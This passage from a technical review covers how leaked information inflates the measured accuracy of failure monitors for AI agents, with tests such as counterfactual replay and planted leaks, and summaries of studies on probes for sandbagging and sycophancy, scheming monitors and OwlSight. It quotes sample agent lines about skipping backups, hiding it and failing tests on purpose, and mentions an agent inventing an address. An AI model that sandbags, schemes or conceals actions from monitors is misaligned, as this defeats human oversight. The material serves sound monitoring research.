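The result can also depend on how the developers change the future data. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a leakage check for trading formulas that alters all prices after a given day in one test and deletes them in another. The formula's values up to that day must stay the same in both tests.

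Deleting later entries can reveal leaks that altering them doesn't. In the running example, the progress feature depends on how many steps the log contains, so deleting the entries after step 10 changes it but altering them doesn't. Either change should reveal an indexing mistake that the paper also describes. Suppose the code looks up the server load from 20 steps earlier. At step 10 that gives a negative position, which the Python library NumPy counts from the end of the array, so in a finished 30-step episode the code would return a value from around step 20.

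The monitor itself can also leak information if it is a neural network that processes a whole log at once and scores each step, because later steps can affect earlier scores. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this kind of leak. They gave each model two texts that differed only in the last token (a word or part of a word) and compared its internal values at all earlier positions. In four correct models whose values they compared bit by bit, the difference was exactly zero, so the choice of tolerance hardly matters for this test. Another check, which compared two ways of running the same model, gave a difference of 0.000185 on a correct model, which was enough to cause a false alarm.

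Two published models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, contain the same programming error. Zamba2 processes text in blocks of 256 tokens and Nemotron-H in blocks of 128, and in both, information from later tokens leaks back across the block boundaries. The error can't show up in a text shorter than one block, and the researchers who found it used only 48 tokens in most of their tests. A monitor that judges at many steps therefore needs tests on long logs as well as short ones.

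### Unlogged reads in CascadeLedger

*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how checking a program's own record of what it read can fail to reveal leaks. In the cascades it studies, a small, cheap language model answers each question first, and a program called a router calls a larger, more expensive model only if that answer looks doubtful. In the experiments, both models' answers are already in a file, so a faulty router could look at the large model's answer, or at the correct answer, before deciding whether to call the large model.

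One set of checks examines the router's log, for example to confirm that a payment precedes every recorded read and that the costs add up. These checks detected 99.8% of the faults that were visible in the log. Hu and colleagues also wrote four routers that secretly used hidden information and recorded nothing unusual. One used the correct answer, and the others used model outputs they had not paid for or the future state of the queue. The log checks detected none of these reads.

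The counterfactual test replays each decision with the same visible information and random numbers but changes some of the hidden information. If the router then acts differently, it must have used the hidden information. With this test added, the audit detected 99.8% of the secret reads and raised no false alarms on clean runs. In 268 of 768 comparisons with a secret read, accepting the faulty run changed the conclusion about which routing policy was better.

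The two runs need to use the same random numbers. When they used independent ones, 7.9% of clean pairs acted differently, compared with none when they shared them. Starting both runs from the same seed is not always enough, because one run may use its random numbers in a different order, so Hu and colleagues matched the individual draws. If a monitor runs its own rollouts from the observed log, it needs matched draws too, or it will fail the test even if it leaks nothing.

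Changing one kind of hidden information at a time detected none of the routers that reacted only to a combination of two, while changing both together detected 99.3% of them. In the running example, a feature might equal 1 only when both the token is about to expire and the backup server is down. The developers should therefore change hidden items together as well as separately.

Most of these detection rates are for faults that the team designed. The full audit also detected 99.2% of 128 faults from the histories of public software projects, and the log checks detected 78.1%. That sample may favour the audit, since the team excluded 26 candidate faults that it couldn't reproduce or replay.

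The test can't detect a leak in the part of the log that stays fixed, such as the simulator's debugging field. It also misses a task instruction that identifies the scenario, so developers still need grouped splits.

### Simulating episodes with no signal

In a no-signal simulation, the developers make the outcome independent of everything the monitor is allowed to observe, then train and test the monitor as usual. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, there is a leak, even if no one suspects a particular column. With 2,000 independent episodes, 30% of them failures, the AUROC of a monitor without leakage falls between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of simulations. A score clearly below 0.5 more likely comes from folds with unequal failure rates than from a leaked feature.

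The simplest version of the test gives every rollout a 30% chance of failing after step 10, whatever happened before. A monitor that reads only observable evidence up to that step can't predict which rollouts will fail, so its AUROC should be 0.5. The eight-rollout count fails the test because its AUROC is 0.71, as calculated earlier, or 1 if the label is "at least four of the eight failed". A count from a separate batch of rollouts has an AUROC of 0.5 and passes.

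A column that records the planted fault also passes, because the fault no longer affects the outcome. To catch such a column, the developers need a version in which hidden state decides the outcome without leaving a trace in the log. They could give an expiring token to a random 30% of episodes, as in the earlier example. The log still doesn't help predict the outcome, but the fault column and any count of failed rollouts from the saved state now score 1.

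In both versions, episodes of the same scenario have unrelated outcomes, so neither reveals a bad split. The developers can test the split by choosing half the scenarios at random and making all their episodes fail, as in the lookup-table example. A monitor that memorises scenarios will then score well above 0.5 unless the split is grouped by scenario.

Removing the signal can also hide a leak. Korkmaz added a biomarker's later value as a feature in simulated data with no genuine signal and tested whether the model beat chance. The test was positive in 6% to 9% of data sets, about the same as without any leak. The later value helps only if the biomarker is related to the outcome, and the simulation had removed that relationship. Similarly, if a random draw decides whether a job fails, the number of error messages at step 15 may be unrelated to the outcome. The developers can catch a leak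 from those messages by deleting the log after step 10.

### Planting a known leak

A clean result means little unless the audit can detect leaks. The developers should add features they know are leaked, run the same tests, and confirm that the tests flag them.

Kim and colleagues planted 24 faults in each of eight models and located all 192. Inspecting the attention mask, which is supposed to block later positions, revealed none of them because the faults were elsewhere in the computation. The team reports a model as clean only if the test has located every fault planted in it, and otherwise lists it as "not audited". One reason for this rule is that a model that has loaded incorrectly may not respond to its input at all. The two texts then produce identical values, and the model looks clean.

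Feature code can go wrong in the same way if it saves its results and reuses them on the next run. Changing the hidden state then has no effect, and every comparison passes. Developers can detect this fault by planting a leak and seeing that it passes too.

Testers should plant several kinds of leak, such as the eight-rollout count, the type of planted fault, and the average wait over the finished episode. Weak leaks are especially useful because even a poor audit can find an exact copy of the label.

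An ordinary held-out test can miss a leak, so it is no substitute for these checks. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) planted a leak by giving a simulated trading strategy the next day's return as a feature, using data on 453 US stocks. The strategy's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by variability) was 34.7 on the 2017–2021 development data and 51.5 on the 2022–2025 held-out data. Buying the stocks in equal amounts and holding them gave ratios of 1.15 and 0.60. The leaked strategy kept its advantage because the held-out data also contained the next day's return.

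Gencay also applied a statistical correction for the number of strategies tried, with scores of at least 0.95 counting as significant. The leaked strategy passed with a score of 1.00. The correction did work against luck. An AI agent's best strategy, from a search with 102 recorded trials, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in development but scored only 0.86 after the correction, and its ratio fell to 0.18 on the held-out data. Gencay made the leak deliberately extreme and notes that a two-digit Sharpe ratio should itself arouse suspicion. A leak that raises a monitor's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.83 is harder to notice because neither score is suspicious in itself.

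### Screening single features and refitting

The developers can also compute the AUROC of each feature on its own and investigate any that seem too predictive. A value near 0 is as suspicious as one near 1, because a model can reverse the feature's ranking. There is no natural threshold, but Korkmaz used one equivalent to an AUROC of at least 0.95 or at most 0.05.

At that threshold, the screen flagged a noisy copy of the outcome in all 50 simulated data sets but never flagged any of the other three leaks. In the ovarian cancer data, it also missed a noisier copy of the outcome, which had an AUROC of 0.77. It would miss the eight-rollout count too, which has an AUROC of 0.71. Lowering the threshold would catch more leaks but also flag legitimate features that predict well. Among data sets without genuine signal, a joint test of all the features was positive in 74% of the leaky ones and 6%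 of the clean ones. When there was genuine signal, the test was positive in every condition, including the clean one.

If a feature looks suspicious, the developers can refit the monitor without it and compare the scores on the same folds. A large drop shows that the monitor relied on the feature, but removing a good legitimate feature has the same effect. A feature can also be leaky even if the scores don't drop. If the table contains both the number and the share of failed rollouts, removing only one doesn't change the scores. The developers should therefore remove features from the same source together.

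The two versions must differ only in leakage. In Korkmaz's cancer data, the most careful version and the leakiest differed by 0.20 in AUROC, but 0.07 of that gap came from a different method of selecting genes, which was unrelated to leakage.

### Why shuffling the labels is not enough

A popular check compares the model's score on the real labels with its scores on shuffled ones. temporalcv's *Example 01*, a tutorial for a tool that validates time-series models, calls this "the definitive leakage detector". But according to the output printed in the same tutorial, the signal the check found could come from legitimate patterns or from leakage.

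Shuffling the labels can show that a monitor's score is not due to luck, but it can't show whether the score comes from observable evidence or leaked information. Suppose two monitors both have an AUROC of 0.71, one from reading the log and the other from using the leaked eight-rollout count. If the developers keep the features fixed and shuffle the labels, both scores drop to about 0.5, because shuffling breaks the link between features and labels whether or not the features are leaked. Retraining on the shuffled labels doesn't help, since the leaked count still matches the old labels.

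The documentation for bioLeak, Korkmaz's software package, gives a similar caveat. A large gap between real and shuffled scores indicates a non-random association, and users need the package's other checks to judge whether the signal is real or leaked. Korkmaz's simulations, which kept the model's predictions fixed while shuffling the labels, show the problem in both directions:

| Simulated data | Positive tests, 100 examples | Positive tests, 1,000 examples |
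|---|---|---|
| Genuine signal, no leak | 57% | 100% |
| No signal, no leak | 8% | 6% |
| No signal, average outcome of each subject leaked | 85% | 100% |
| No signal, later biomarker value added | 9% | 6% |

A positive result is therefore normal for a good model without a leak, and a negative result doesn't rule out a leak. In the ovarian cancer data, all four versions of the model, from the most careful to the leakiest, had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

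Shuffling the labels is more useful if the developers do it before they compute the features. Suppose a feature is the average label of all 20 episodes of a scenario, including the one the monitor is judging. If 30% of the labels are failures and the developers compute the averages from shuffled labels, the feature has an AUROC of about 0.64, even though the shuffled labels are unrelated to what happened in the episodes.

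This version still misses the eight-rollout count if the developers shuffle only the label column. To catch it, they can randomly swap complete sets of eight rollouts between episodes and recompute both the label and the count. The AUROC of features from the log then drops to about 0.5, while the count keeps its full AUROC. This form of no-signal test needs no new simulations.

### Summary of the tests

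Korkmaz says plainly that *bioLeak* does not prove the absence of leakage, and the same is true of these six tests together. Each has gaps, some of which the others cover:

| Test | Pass condition | Catches | Misses | Eight-rollout count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The deployment log alone gives the same feature values | Inputs that only the simulator has | Labels inside stored tables; fields that only simulated logs contain | Fails |
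| Label invariance | Changing held-out labels leaves held-out features unchanged | Features computed from an episode's own label | Hidden state; features that bypass the changed record | Passes if only the label column changes; fails if the rollout's outcome changes |
| Hidden-state change | Features and scores stay the same | Hidden state, later events and shared rollouts, even if no log records the read | Leaks inside the fixed log; related examples | Fails |
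| No-signal simulation | AUROC is close to 0.5 | Leaks that no one has suspected | Later values that matter only when there is a real signal | Fails, at 0.71 |
| Planted leak | The audit finds every planted leak | Tests that do not work | Kinds of leak that no one planted | Useful as a planted leak |
| Single-feature screen and refit | Every unusually strong feature has a legitimate source | Near-copies of the label | Weak leaks and combinations of features | Not flagged, at 0.71 |

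## Monitors that read the transcripts of language-model agents

So far, each input to the monitor has been a column that the developers could delete. Many monitors of AI agents instead read the transcript, which records the agent's instructions, messages and actions, and the replies it receives. Others read activations, the numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. In either case, a leak can be a few words among thousands, with no column name to draw attention to it.

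### Leaks inside the text

Suppose the server-maintenance monitor is now a language model that reads the log up to step 10. The answer can get into that text in several ways:

| Leaked text | Example | Why a live monitor would not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that induced the behaviour | "Skip the backup and don't mention it", in the agent's standing instructions (its system prompt) | The developers wrote the line to produce failures |
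| Phrase typical of the simulator | The simulated server writes "credential stale" only in scenarios with a planted fault | Real servers use other words, or give no warning |
| Grader's message | "3 of 5 checks failed" | The grader runs after the job |
| End of the episode | "Step limit reached" | At step 10, the job is still running |

Replaying the deployment log catches such text if the export leaves it out, but changing hidden state doesn't catch it, because that test keeps the log fixed.

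A test result isn't a leak if live agents run the same tests, but a monitor that relies on it can't raise an alarm before the test reports a failure. In a coding episode from *Dream2Discern*, one agent replaced a correct function with a wrong one at step 7, and the environment reported a failed test at step 9. A monitor trained without the paper's method raised its alarm only at step 9.

### What linear probes detect

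A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. It is appealing partly because activations might reveal something that the model doesn't write down. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examined probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than the model could), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the researchers filtered out textual evidence of the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. Researchers already filter text this way when they evaluate monitors that read only a model's output.

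Filtering is harder with activations than with text. A language model carries information from earlier words into its activations at later ones, so a probe that uses only the answer's activations may still pick up the instruction before it. The researchers could delete the instruction and run the model on the remaining text, but the activations would come from a model that is reading a sandbagged answer rather than sandbagging.

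Model organisms, which are models trained to show a behaviour without being instructed to, avoid this problem. The study's probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias on model organisms whose outputs never mention the behaviour, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, they reached 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89. This comparison changes the model as well as the text, and a probe may do worse on a retrained model for other reasons, but the result agrees with the filtering experiment.

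*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful signal should score about 0.5, but a score below 0.10 means the probe almost always ranked malicious prompts below harmless ones. Either the probe associated the remaining words with the wrong class, or the deletions changed the two groups of prompts differently.

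The paper also compares harmless and malicious prompts that use the same words, which doesn't require deleting anything. For the maintenance agent, such a pair might be "verify the backup, then delete the database" and "delete the backup, then verify the database". A probe that only counts words would give both the same score.

### Artefact or evidence

These results may mean that the probe learned to recognise the instruction to sandbag, which was in the prompt only because the researchers needed examples of sandbagging. A model that sandbags without being told to has no such instruction in its prompt, so on this reading the 0.51 is a better guide than the 0.89 to the probe's performance in deployment.

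The other reading is that the text is real evidence. If an agent writes "I'll fail this test on purpose" in its reasoning, a deployed monitor that can read the reasoning should use that statement, and removing it would make the monitor look worse than it is. Both readings can be right about different parts of the same transcript, and a single sentence can be hard to classify. "As instructed, I should underperform" is reasoning, but a model without the instruction wouldn't write it.

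Developers can decide between the readings in two steps. They first check whether the live log would contain the passage when the monitor has to judge. If it wouldn't, they remove it from all episodes and refit the monitor. If it would, they separate the text from the behaviour by collecting all four combinations:

| | Agent misbehaves | Agent behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating text present | The usual positive examples | Agent ignores the instruction |
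| Incriminating text absent | Model organism, or unprompted misbehaviour | The usual negative examples |

The developers can't use the usual examples to tell whether a monitor detects the text or the misbehaviour, because the two always occur together. They should instead compute the AUROC on examples where only one is present, with misbehaviour without the text as the positive class and good behaviour with the text as the negative class. A monitor that detects the misbehaviour will score close to 1, and one that detects only the text will score close to 0.

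If the monitor scores close to 0, the text is useful only to the extent that it accompanies the behaviour in live use. An experimenter's instruction rarely will, but an agent's own statement of its plans may.

### Who may see what in OwlSight

A monitor's instructions can leak too. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, describe a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and answers a question about it. They call the question a Factor. One Factor asks whether a particular appeal to authority moved the model towards answer B. If the person or program writing the question knew the label, the wording could give a hint. The team therefore restricted what each component could see:

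| Component | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the Factor | Task description, metadata, lists of known methods or skills | Labels, final responses, rewards, outcomes, evidence from the reasoning |
| Judge that labels the reasoning | Factor and full reasoning | Earlier labels, rewards, results of automatic checks |
| Monitor | Task, Factor and full reasoning | Final response, tool results, outcomes |

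The team fixes each Factor before anyone labels the reasoning. The one exception to the first row is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, because the task description often doesn't reveal what the exploit might be. In that case, a program may read up to three unlabelled pieces of reasoning to find candidates. A later step, given only the task, writes the Factor, which must not copy evidence from the reasoning. Versions of a task that apply different kinds of pressure share a Factor, so its wording doesn't identify the version.

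These rules don't make the labels independent of the input. For six of the eleven categories, the training labels come from a judge that reads the same reasoning as the monitor, so the monitor may partly learn to imitate the judge. Yan and colleagues score the monitor by multiplying the share of positives it catches by the share of negatives it clears, so a coin toss would score 25 and a perfect monitor 100. Their monitor scored 89 for hallucination and 93 for jailbreaks, where the test labels also come from the reasoning, but only 39 for instruction following, where the label depends on a final response that the monitor never sees. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so taking the labels from the text the monitor reads may explain only part of the gap.

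The sandbagging results may partly reflect the kind of textual cue that the probe study found. On a pool of prompted and normal runs, OwlSight scored 97, and four general-purpose language models scored between 80 and 96. On a separate test that measures the effect of a controlled intervention, OwlSight scored 53 and the others between 29 and 52. The second test adjusts its scores for the size of that effect and uses a different agent, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, prompted runs may be easy to recognise because the prompt leaves traces in the reasoning.

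The team grouped related examples before splitting them into training, validation and holdout sets, and no group appears in more than one set. The 25,503 questions concern 11,449 pieces of reasoning and form 5,330 groups. Depending on the source, a group may be a mathematics problem, a deception scenario or an instruction-following task with all its variants. The main tests also use different benchmarks from those used in training. The team did not search further for near-duplicates, so two almost identical problems from different sources could still end up in different sets.

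### Monitors tuned on synthetic transcripts

In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 2,000 synthetic transcripts. Half contained scheming, in which an agent deceives people about what it is doing while it pursues goals they don't want. Other language models acted as labellers and filtered out bad examples. They had more information than the monitors, including the attack strategy that the agent had been told to use and other records from the generation process. The monitors saw only user messages, tool calls and tool outputs, without the secret instruction or the agent's reasoning.

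If the filter had only the monitor's information, both would probably overlook the same cases. The filter would discard subtle scheming that it failed to recognise, and the remaining data would make the monitor look better than it is. A filter that is given the strategy only has to confirm that the agent carried it out.

Monitors selected using only synthetic transcripts also detected scheming in 7,500 transcripts of agents running real code in isolated test environments. Executable checks determined whether the agent had completed its secret task, rather than a language model's judgment. Trying a range of prompts and keeping the best worked as well as more extensive optimisation, and further optimisation led to overfitting. The agents in these tests were still following a secret instruction, and the tests excluded the roughly 49% of instructed runs in which the agent didn't complete the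 task. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the monitors detect failed attempts or scheming that no one has requested.

The five test environments came from a collection called ControlArena, and one of them was SHADE-Arena. OwlSight took its sabotage training data from ControlArena and its test data from SHADE-Arena, so the two sets are separate only if the training set left out ControlArena's version of SHADE-Arena. Developers should compare the tasks, not only the names, before treating two benchmarks as unrelated.

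### Prefix branching

OwlSight and the scheming monitors read finished reasoning or transcripts. A monitor meant to prevent a failure must judge from a prefix of the transcript, and it needs a label for the point where that prefix ends. In the running example, the label comes from rollouts in which the agent continues from that point. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) also run rollouts of the alternatives to continuing.

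A failure score does not distinguish jobs that a person could still rescue from jobs that no one can. Suppose two maintenance jobs each have an 80% chance of failure. In one, the access token is about to expire, so it is worth handing the job to a person, who could renew it. In the other, the agent has already deleted the only copy of the database, so a handover would not help.

Prefix branching works as follows:

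1. Replay a recorded episode up to a chosen step, and keep the replay only if every step matches the original.
2. From that point, run each available action separately, such as continuing, handing over to an expert or quitting.
3. Score each outcome. In ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks described in text, success earns 1 and failure costs 1, with small charges for handing over and for each step. Quitting scores 0.
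4. Train a controller to choose an action from features of the prefix, using these scores as labels.
5. In deployment, let the controller read the prefix and choose one action. It never runs a trial branch.

The controller's features come only from the prefix, so the branches affect only its training labels. Zhang and colleagues also excluded previews, which are features of what an intervention would produce, from the main comparisons. An operator could legitimately compute a preview at run time, but it would give the controller more information than was available to the failure score it was compared with.

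All prefixes of an episode stay in the same part of the data. For the main ALFWorld experiments, the team also checked that none of the 84 test tasks appeared in any run's training or validation data. They did not check this for the other offline experiments, where two episodes of the same task could be in different parts of the data.

They measured regret, the score of the best branch minus the score of the branch that the controller chose. In the following comparison, the features and the type of model stay the same and only the training label changes, except that the last row uses two predictions and a matching decision rule:

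| Training label | Regret, main experiments | Regret, mostly mid-episode |
|---|---|---|
| Failure after continuing | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Score after continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Score after handing over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both scores | 0.069 | 0.095 |

The failure label does badly because high-risk prefixes need different responses. Where the predicted risk was above 0.7, handing over was best for 46% of prefixes and quitting for 48%. Better calibration can't separate the two groups, because it changes the risk scores without changing their order. Recalibrating the agent's own confidence score reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318.

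In one comparison, the team deliberately leaked information to the failure score by using the test outcomes to pick its alarm thresholds. The failure score still had a regret of 0.275, compared with 0.229 for a single score trained on intervention outcomes, with its settings chosen on validation data. The leak favoured the failure score, so it can't explain why that score did worse.

In these offline experiments, the expert was ALFWorld's built-in planner. A live test on 300 new tasks used the language model GPT-5.4 as the expert. The controller handed over 35% of episodes, and the success rate was 45%. With the failure score, 48% of episodes were handed over and the success rate was 37%. Handing over every episode gave a success rate of 40%. However, the controller's average score was 0.020, little better than the −0.010 it would have scored by quitting at the first decision. The offline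 gains were also much smaller outside ALFWorld. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the reduction in regret was 0.019 and its interval included zero.

Each branch ran only once, so luck affects the labels. When the team repeated two of the actions five times from 72 ALFWorld prefixes, the best action changed for 4.2% of the prefixes. Collecting both branches took about twice as long as running the continuation alone, which is a moderate increase. In a separate experiment with four actions, collecting only a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the gain.

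### Deciding when a prefix counts as failing

An episode that fails at step 30 may have gone well until step 20. If the developers label all of its prefixes "failure", the monitor learns to raise alarms about good work. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* uses a language model to read each failed episode after it ends and find the first critical error that the agent never corrected. Prefixes before that step are labelled as on track, and later ones as failing. In 80% of 150 episodes, the model placed this error within one step of the human choice. The labels depend on later steps, which the monitor's inputs exclude.

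The first group of inputs has 31 measures of what has happened so far, such as repeated actions and errors. The second has 18 measures of how consistently the agent answers when asked several times, from the same context, what it intends to do next. A live monitor can collect both groups without access to the agent's activations, although the repeated questions require extra computation. Combining the two groups gave an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.74 to 0.85 on another, depending on the agent's language model.

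With these labels, the step number alone can predict the label, because the positive prefixes are the later ones in failed episodes. The monitor has access to the step number, so this isn't leakage. But an AUROC pooled across steps partly measures how well the monitor separates early prefixes from late ones. The researchers reduced this effect by converting counts of repetitions and errors to rates. Developers can remove it from the score by computing the AUROC separately at each step.

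*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) labels each prefix, meaning the steps so far, using the episode's final outcome and a warning horizon. With a horizon of three, a prefix is positive if the episode ends in failure within three more steps. The monitor receives only the task and the prefix. A language model used training episodes to propose the program that extracts fields from each step, and the team then froze that program. PrefixGuard ranked failing prefixes better than every trained baseline in all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. With thresholds set for about 10% false alarms, it caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

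A monitor can get a high detection rate without giving useful warning, by recognising that an episode is about to end. On three of the four benchmarks, two older methods caught 81% to 100% of failures, but mostly just before the end. The baselines' average lead was 0.03 to 0.12, compared with 0.15 to 0.39 for PrefixGuard, where a higher number means an earlier alarm.

Huang and colleagues divided the episodes 70/10/10/10 into training, calibration, validation and test sets. The episodes come from 39 language models and 17 agent programs working on four benchmarks, so many of them share a task. The results apply to new tasks only if the split put all attempts at the same task in the same set.

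### Choosing training prefixes by annotation

*Dream2Discern* uses annotations to choose training prefixes. From a failed episode, it takes only prefixes that end at or after the decisive error. The annotation can therefore leak through prefix length, even though the monitor doesn't receive it as an input. If most decisive errors happen after step 10 and prefixes of successful episodes can end at any step, nearly all the short training prefixes come from successes. The monitor can then learn to treat short prefixes as safe, a pattern that exists only because of how the developers chose the examples.

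The paper's selection procedure largely prevents this. For each successful episode, it draws a starting step from the distribution of decisive errors in failed episodes. It then keeps equal numbers of successes and failures for each combination of ending step, distance from the starting step, and whether the prefix reaches the end of the episode, so the number of steps does not help predict the outcome in the resulting pool.

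Some of the imbalance can return during training, because the program draws an episode first and then one of its prefixes. Suppose one failed episode supplies a prefix ending at step 5 and another supplies prefixes ending at steps 6 and 7. One successful episode supplies prefixes ending at steps 5 and 6, and another supplies one ending at step 7. The pool then has one successful and one failed prefix at each step. But half of the failures drawn end at step 5, compared with a quarter of the successes. If the program draws equal numbers of both, two-thirds of the examples ending at step 5 are failures. The effect may cancel out over thousands of episodes. Developers can check by training a classifier on the examples as drawn, with the number of steps as its only input.

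This kind of leak wouldn't necessarily raise the test score. The test uses every prefix of each episode except the last, without selection by annotation, so a rule that the monitor learned from the selection could just as well lower the score.

Length can affect the test in another way, because the paper ranks episodes by their highest score at any step. Suppose failed episodes have 20 steps, successful ones have 10, and a monitor gives each prefix an independent random score. With the final step excluded, a failed episode has 19 chances at a high score and a successful one has nine. The AUROC is then 19/(19 + 9), or 0.68, even though the scores contain no information about the outcome. A live monitor also has more chances to raise an alarm in a longer job, but at step 10 the number of remaining steps is unknown. Real scores at neighbouring steps are similar, which weakens the effect. The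 effect was probably small in this paper, since two measures based on the most surprising or uncertain word in the text scored only 0.45 and 0.54 on its main benchmark under the same ranking rule.

The training and test sets of that benchmark also overlapped slightly, with 26 of the 332 test episodes involving tasks related to those in the training set. The larger version of the monitor classified 91.5% of test episodes correctly. Even if it got all 26 right, it was right on at least 90.7% of the others, so the overlap can explain little of its accuracy. On the second benchmark, where the test episodes come from templates that never appear in training, the same version was right 87.5% of the time.

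### Complete transcripts and early warning

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise unsafe agent behaviour that no attacker has caused. In one example, an agent looks up a hotel's address, gets an error and invents an address. The benchmark has 596 transcripts with an average of 24 steps. The main measure of detection is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases that the model finds. The paper averages F1 over the safe and unsafe classes and reports it out of 100.

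Several strong models scored above 80 on complete transcripts. These scores don't measure how well a model would warn of trouble early, when it would see only the beginning of a transcript. Such a prefix may stop before the agent has made its mistake, or after the mistake but before its consequences are visible. Wang and colleagues also test models on prefixes, as an offline substitute for live monitoring, and a developer who wants early warning needs scores from that kind of test.

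Even on complete transcripts, finding the mistake was much harder than detecting that there was one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 for detection but 36.07 when it also had to locate the error to within three steps and give its exact type. A monitor may therefore detect from the later steps of an episode that something went wrong without being able to identify where the error occurred.

Most of the unsafe transcripts started as safe ones. A model proposed the location and type of one to three errors, and the pipeline then rewrote the affected steps and expanded the result into a full transcript. Human reviewers checked the results, but the rewriting may have left traces in the wording that safe transcripts lack. Wang and colleagues could test for this by putting some safe transcripts through the same rewriting without inserting an error, then checking whether a monitor flags them.

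## Measuring the inflation and reporting what remains

Developers can measure how much leakage has raised a monitor's score by training and testing it in four ways: with all features or only the observable ones, and with random or grouped splits. These AUROCs for the server-maintenance monitor are invented:

| Features | Random split | Split by scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Observable only | 0.84 | 0.72 |

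"All" includes simulator-only features, such as the access token's remaining lifetime, but leaves out the share of failed rollouts, which alone would give an AUROC of 1.

Only the 0.72 estimates how well the monitor will do on new jobs. The 0.91 is inflated by features that no live job has, the 0.84 by having episodes of the same scenario in the training set, and the 0.97 by both. All four versions should use the same type of model and settings, and each column should use one set of folds. Otherwise the differences will partly reflect changes unrelated to leakage.

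### Why the drops do not add up

Removing the simulator-only features lowers the score of 0.97 by 0.13, and grouping the split lowers it by 0.06. Doing both lowers it by 0.25, which is more than the sum of the separate drops (0.19), because each leak can partly replace the other. A monitor that has the token's lifetime gains little from recognising the scenario, so the score stays high until the developers fix both problems. A developer who only groups the split would see a drop of 0.06 and could wrongly conclude that there was little leakage.

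The same figures show the reverse when 0.72 is the starting point. The leaked features alone add 0.19 and the random split alone adds 0.12, but together they add 0.25 rather than 0.31. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found this pattern in 91.8% of data sets after combining four mistakes: scaling the features on all the data, selecting features with all the labels, copying test examples into the training set, and choosing settings on the test set. The median ratio of the combined inflation to the sum of the separate inflations was only 0.03.

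Roth's proposed ceiling, set by the largest leak, can't fully explain the result. The largest of four numbers is at least a quarter of their sum, so a ceiling alone would give a ratio of at least 0.25. The direction of the result is easier to trust than its size.

Some of the removed features carried real signal, so part of the drop from 0.91 to 0.72 is a loss of real accuracy. If the developers restored the average wait for a reply, computed from only the first ten steps, the grouped score might rise to 0.75, which would then be the right figure to report.

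### How large the inflation is by type

Roth measured the effect of individual mistakes using 2,047 public data sets with two-class labels. For each mistake, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation once correctly and once with the mistake, using the same folds, and compared the AUROCs. The median data set had 1,901 examples and 18 features, about the size of the running example. Sharma made a similar comparison on eight data sets, with five mistakes, three types of model and five random splits, for a total of 600 paired comparisons.

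| Mistake | Change in AUROC, Roth | Change in AUROC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling features on all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values from all the data | Not reported | −0.001 |
| Selecting features with all the labels | +0.001; +0.018 with many features per example | +0.019 |
| Replacing categories with their average label | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Copying test examples into the training set | +0.013 to +0.026 | +0.015 |
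| Choosing the best of 10 configurations on the test set | +0.040 | Not tested |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 or +0.016 | Not tested |
| Splitting time-ordered data at random | +0.023 | Not tested |
| Splitting grouped data at random | +0.01 | Not tested |

Feature selection is harmless on Roth's typical data sets but has one of the larger effects in Sharma's, probably because of the number of features. Sharma added 150 to 300 columns of noise to every data set, which gave the selection step many chance correlations to find. The 49 of Roth's data sets that had more than one feature per ten examples gave nearly the same result as Sharma's.

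Two of Roth's larger figures may overstate the inflation. Picking the best of ten seeds raised the AUROC by 0.045 in one experiment, but in another the gain was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which produces the same model whatever the seed. The 0.040 gain from choosing among configurations is not all inflation, because Roth compared the winner with a configuration picked at random, and some configurations really are better. Roth attributes about 90% of that gain to chance at the median data set size, but this estimate relies on the larger seed effects. With 0.016, the share would be nearer 40%.

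A leak can also add more on a hard problem than an average across data sets suggests. Five of Sharma's data sets had AUROCs above 0.95 without any leak, which left little room for improvement. Replacing categories with their average label raised the AUROC by an average of 0.004 on those five and 0.057 on the other three. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.72 without a leak is more like the other three.

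The inflation also depends on the type of model. In Sharma's benchmark, copied test examples raised scores by 0.026 for random forests and 0.007 for logistic regression, while leaked feature selection raised them by 0.007 for random forests and 0.025 for logistic regression. Developers therefore can't correct their own score by subtracting a figure in the table.

Neither study covers the leaks that are most specific to simulation. Roth leaves out illegitimate features that only someone with knowledge of the subject would recognise, and Sharma leaves out stand-ins for the label and measurements made after the outcome. The effects of these leaks can be far larger. In the student data from Lê and colleagues, later records raised the AUROC by 0.25. Roth's figure for grouped data comes from a single data set on advertising clicks, because most public data sets no longer contain the identifiers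 needed to form groups. It is weak evidence about a monitor with 20 episodes per scenario.

### Precision, recall and a leak that AUROC barely registers

Recall is the share of failures that a monitor catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, but precision does:

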